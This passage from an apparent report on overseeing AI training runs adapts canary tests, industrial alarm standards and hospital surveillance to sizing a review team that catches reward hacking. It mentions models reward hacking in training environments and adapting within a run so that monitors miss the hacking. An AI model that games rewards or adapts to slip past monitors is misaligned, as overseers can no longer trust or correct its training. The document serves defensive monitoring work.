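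Canary tests work especially well for changes to a lab's monitors. Before a new monitor version replaces the old one, both can score the same rollouts, so any difference in scores must come from the monitor. New environments are harder to test this way. In the rubric-based experiments, hacking took from 68 to 478 steps to appear, so a short trial would often miss it. A lab could still introduce each new environment in four runs before using it in 40. If the trial revealed a fault, the lab would have to roll back four runs instead of 40, saving $1.9 million at the earlier price of about $54,000 each.

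Companies can also shorten tests by adjusting for known differences between users. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that this clearly shortened a streaming company's canary test. A lab could adjust for each task's usual rate of false flags. If this reduced the correlation between attempts at the same task from 0.3 to 0.1, then at an average run length of 5,000, the delay in detecting a rise in hacking from 1% to 5% would fall from 23 steps to about 10.

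The lab should adjust only for facts that the current model cannot influence, such as which task it received and how often monitors flagged earlier honest attempts. Adjusting for answer length, which the model can influence, could hide hacking.

### How many alarms people can handle

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. The term is common in hospitals, but industrial plants have more detailed numerical guidance. The main guides are EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191, and the American standard ISA-18.2.

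The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both to define an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. Under that definition, an unusual chart that needs no response should not set off an alarm. The next table, based on figures in the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), compares EEMUA's recommendations with typical rates in industry.

| Source of the figures | Alarms in a typical day | Alarms still active at a typical moment | Alarms in the busiest ten minutes |
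|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA's recommendation | 144 | 9 | 10 |
| Oil and gas plants | 1,200 | 50 | 220 |
| Petrochemical plants | 1,500 | 100 | 180 |
| Power plants | 2,000 | 65 | 350 |
| Other industries | 900 | 35 | 180 |

The recommended rate of 144 alarms a day is one every ten minutes. Typical plants had 6 to 14 times as many, and alarms came even faster at peak times. At 350 alarms in ten minutes, an operator has less than two seconds for each.

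These limits are rough guides to what an operator can handle. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* puts the long-term maximum at 12 alarms an hour. It explains that such targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and calls them a reasonable starting point for a new programme.

The guides also advise limiting how many alarms are marked urgent. According to ABB, which makes industrial control systems, EEMUA recommends that about 5% of alarms have high priority and 15% medium priority. If a lab marks half its alarms as urgent, the label no longer helps staff decide which to handle first.

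The hospital records offer limited evidence on how people treat repeated alarms. The Care Quality Commission pursued 79% of first alerts but only 44% of those that followed another alert for the same condition at the same hospital within a year. This may have been sensible, since some repeats overlapped with cases that were already open, and investigations of repeated alerts found problems with care less often. But a lab that treats repeats as less important could miss a failed repair, so it should check whether the first alarm's cause is gone before dismissing the second.

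### An alarm budget for a review team

A plant operator may need only a few minutes for each alarm, while the earlier cost estimate included 20 hours of staff time for investigating a pause. A lab should therefore set its budget in reviewer hours and include time spent on real alarms.

The hypothetical fleet completes 200 × 48 = 9,600 run-steps a day. If hacking begins at 1 in 2,000 steps and the average run length is 15,000, the lab can expect about 4.8 real alarms a day and 0.64 false ones. Investigating all of them fully would take 109 hours a day. False alarms account for only 13 of those hours, so raising the threshold would barely reduce the workload.

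Staged checks and grouping would help much more. Suppose a one-hour first check clears 80% of false alarms, and an average of three runs share each faulty environment, so one investigation covers all three. Reviewers also read 300 random unflagged rollouts a week for each of the three monitor versions to check what the monitors miss.

| Work | Number per day | Time for each | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
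| First check of every alarm | 5.4 | 1 hour | 5.4 |
| Investigation of real problems | 1.6 | 20 hours | 32 |
| Investigation of false alarms that pass the first check | 0.13 | 20 hours | 2.6 |
| Reading random unflagged rollouts | 129 | 5 minutes | 10.7 |
| Total | | | About 51 |

The team has 12 reviewers on duty every day, each with six hours for this work, for a total of 72 hours a day. It should not plan to use all of them, because alarms arrive irregularly. In the simplest model of a queue with one worker, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the length of an average job, where *u* is the share of time the worker is busy. The average wait is therefore four times the length of an average job when the worker is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times at 95%. Waits are shorter when a team shares its work, but they still rise steeply as the team approaches full capacity.

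If the lab keeps its reviewers at most 80% busy, it has about 58 hours a day to allocate. Real alarms and random samples take 47.5, which leaves about 10 for false alarms. Each false alarm takes an average of five hours, one for the first check and a one-in-five chance of another 20. The team can therefore handle about two a day, so the minimum average run length is

9,600 / 2 = 4,800 steps

The 15,000 steps from the cost rule is well above this minimum. With 10 reviewers instead of 12, the team could handle only one false alarm every ten days, so the minimum would rise to about 96,000 steps, which would add about five steps to the detection delay. The lab would do better to hire more reviewers or speed up real investigations, which take most of the time.

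Teams also need a separate plan for sudden peaks in alarms. IChemE gives the example of an alarm flood that starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The hypothetical team works on a much slower timescale, so it could count alarms by the day. If its alarms were independent, more than 12 would arrive on only about one day in 250. A thirteenth alarm in a day would therefore be a good reason to stop treating the alarms separately and look for a shared cause, such as a monitor update or a faulty environment.

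### Faster runs and models that adapt

Hospital investigations are far too slow for a lab to copy directly. The median time from a chart crossing its threshold to the alert letter was 15 weeks, and the regulator then kept the case open for another 23 weeks, while a 400-step training run lasts just over eight days. Vaccine researchers sometimes wait 12 weeks for complete records, but a lab gets its data much sooner. However, a healthy run can change more in a week than a hospital's death rate does in a year, so the lab's baselines go out of date faster.

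Medical monitoring also has less trouble with subjects that adapt to the measurements, since a vaccine's side effects do not change when they are monitored. Hospitals can adapt, though, and not always by improving care. The model that predicts deaths uses records of patients' other illnesses, so a hospital that records more of them raises its expected deaths and lowers its apparent risk, even if its patients fare no better. Many hospitals did have real gaps in their records, so honest corrections are hard to distinguish from attempts to look better.

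An AI model can adapt even within a single run, as the models in Wong and colleagues' experiments did. Hospital regulators can check suspicious improvements by reading case notes. A lab can likewise check its own by reading unflagged rollouts, particularly when a repair appears to have worked.
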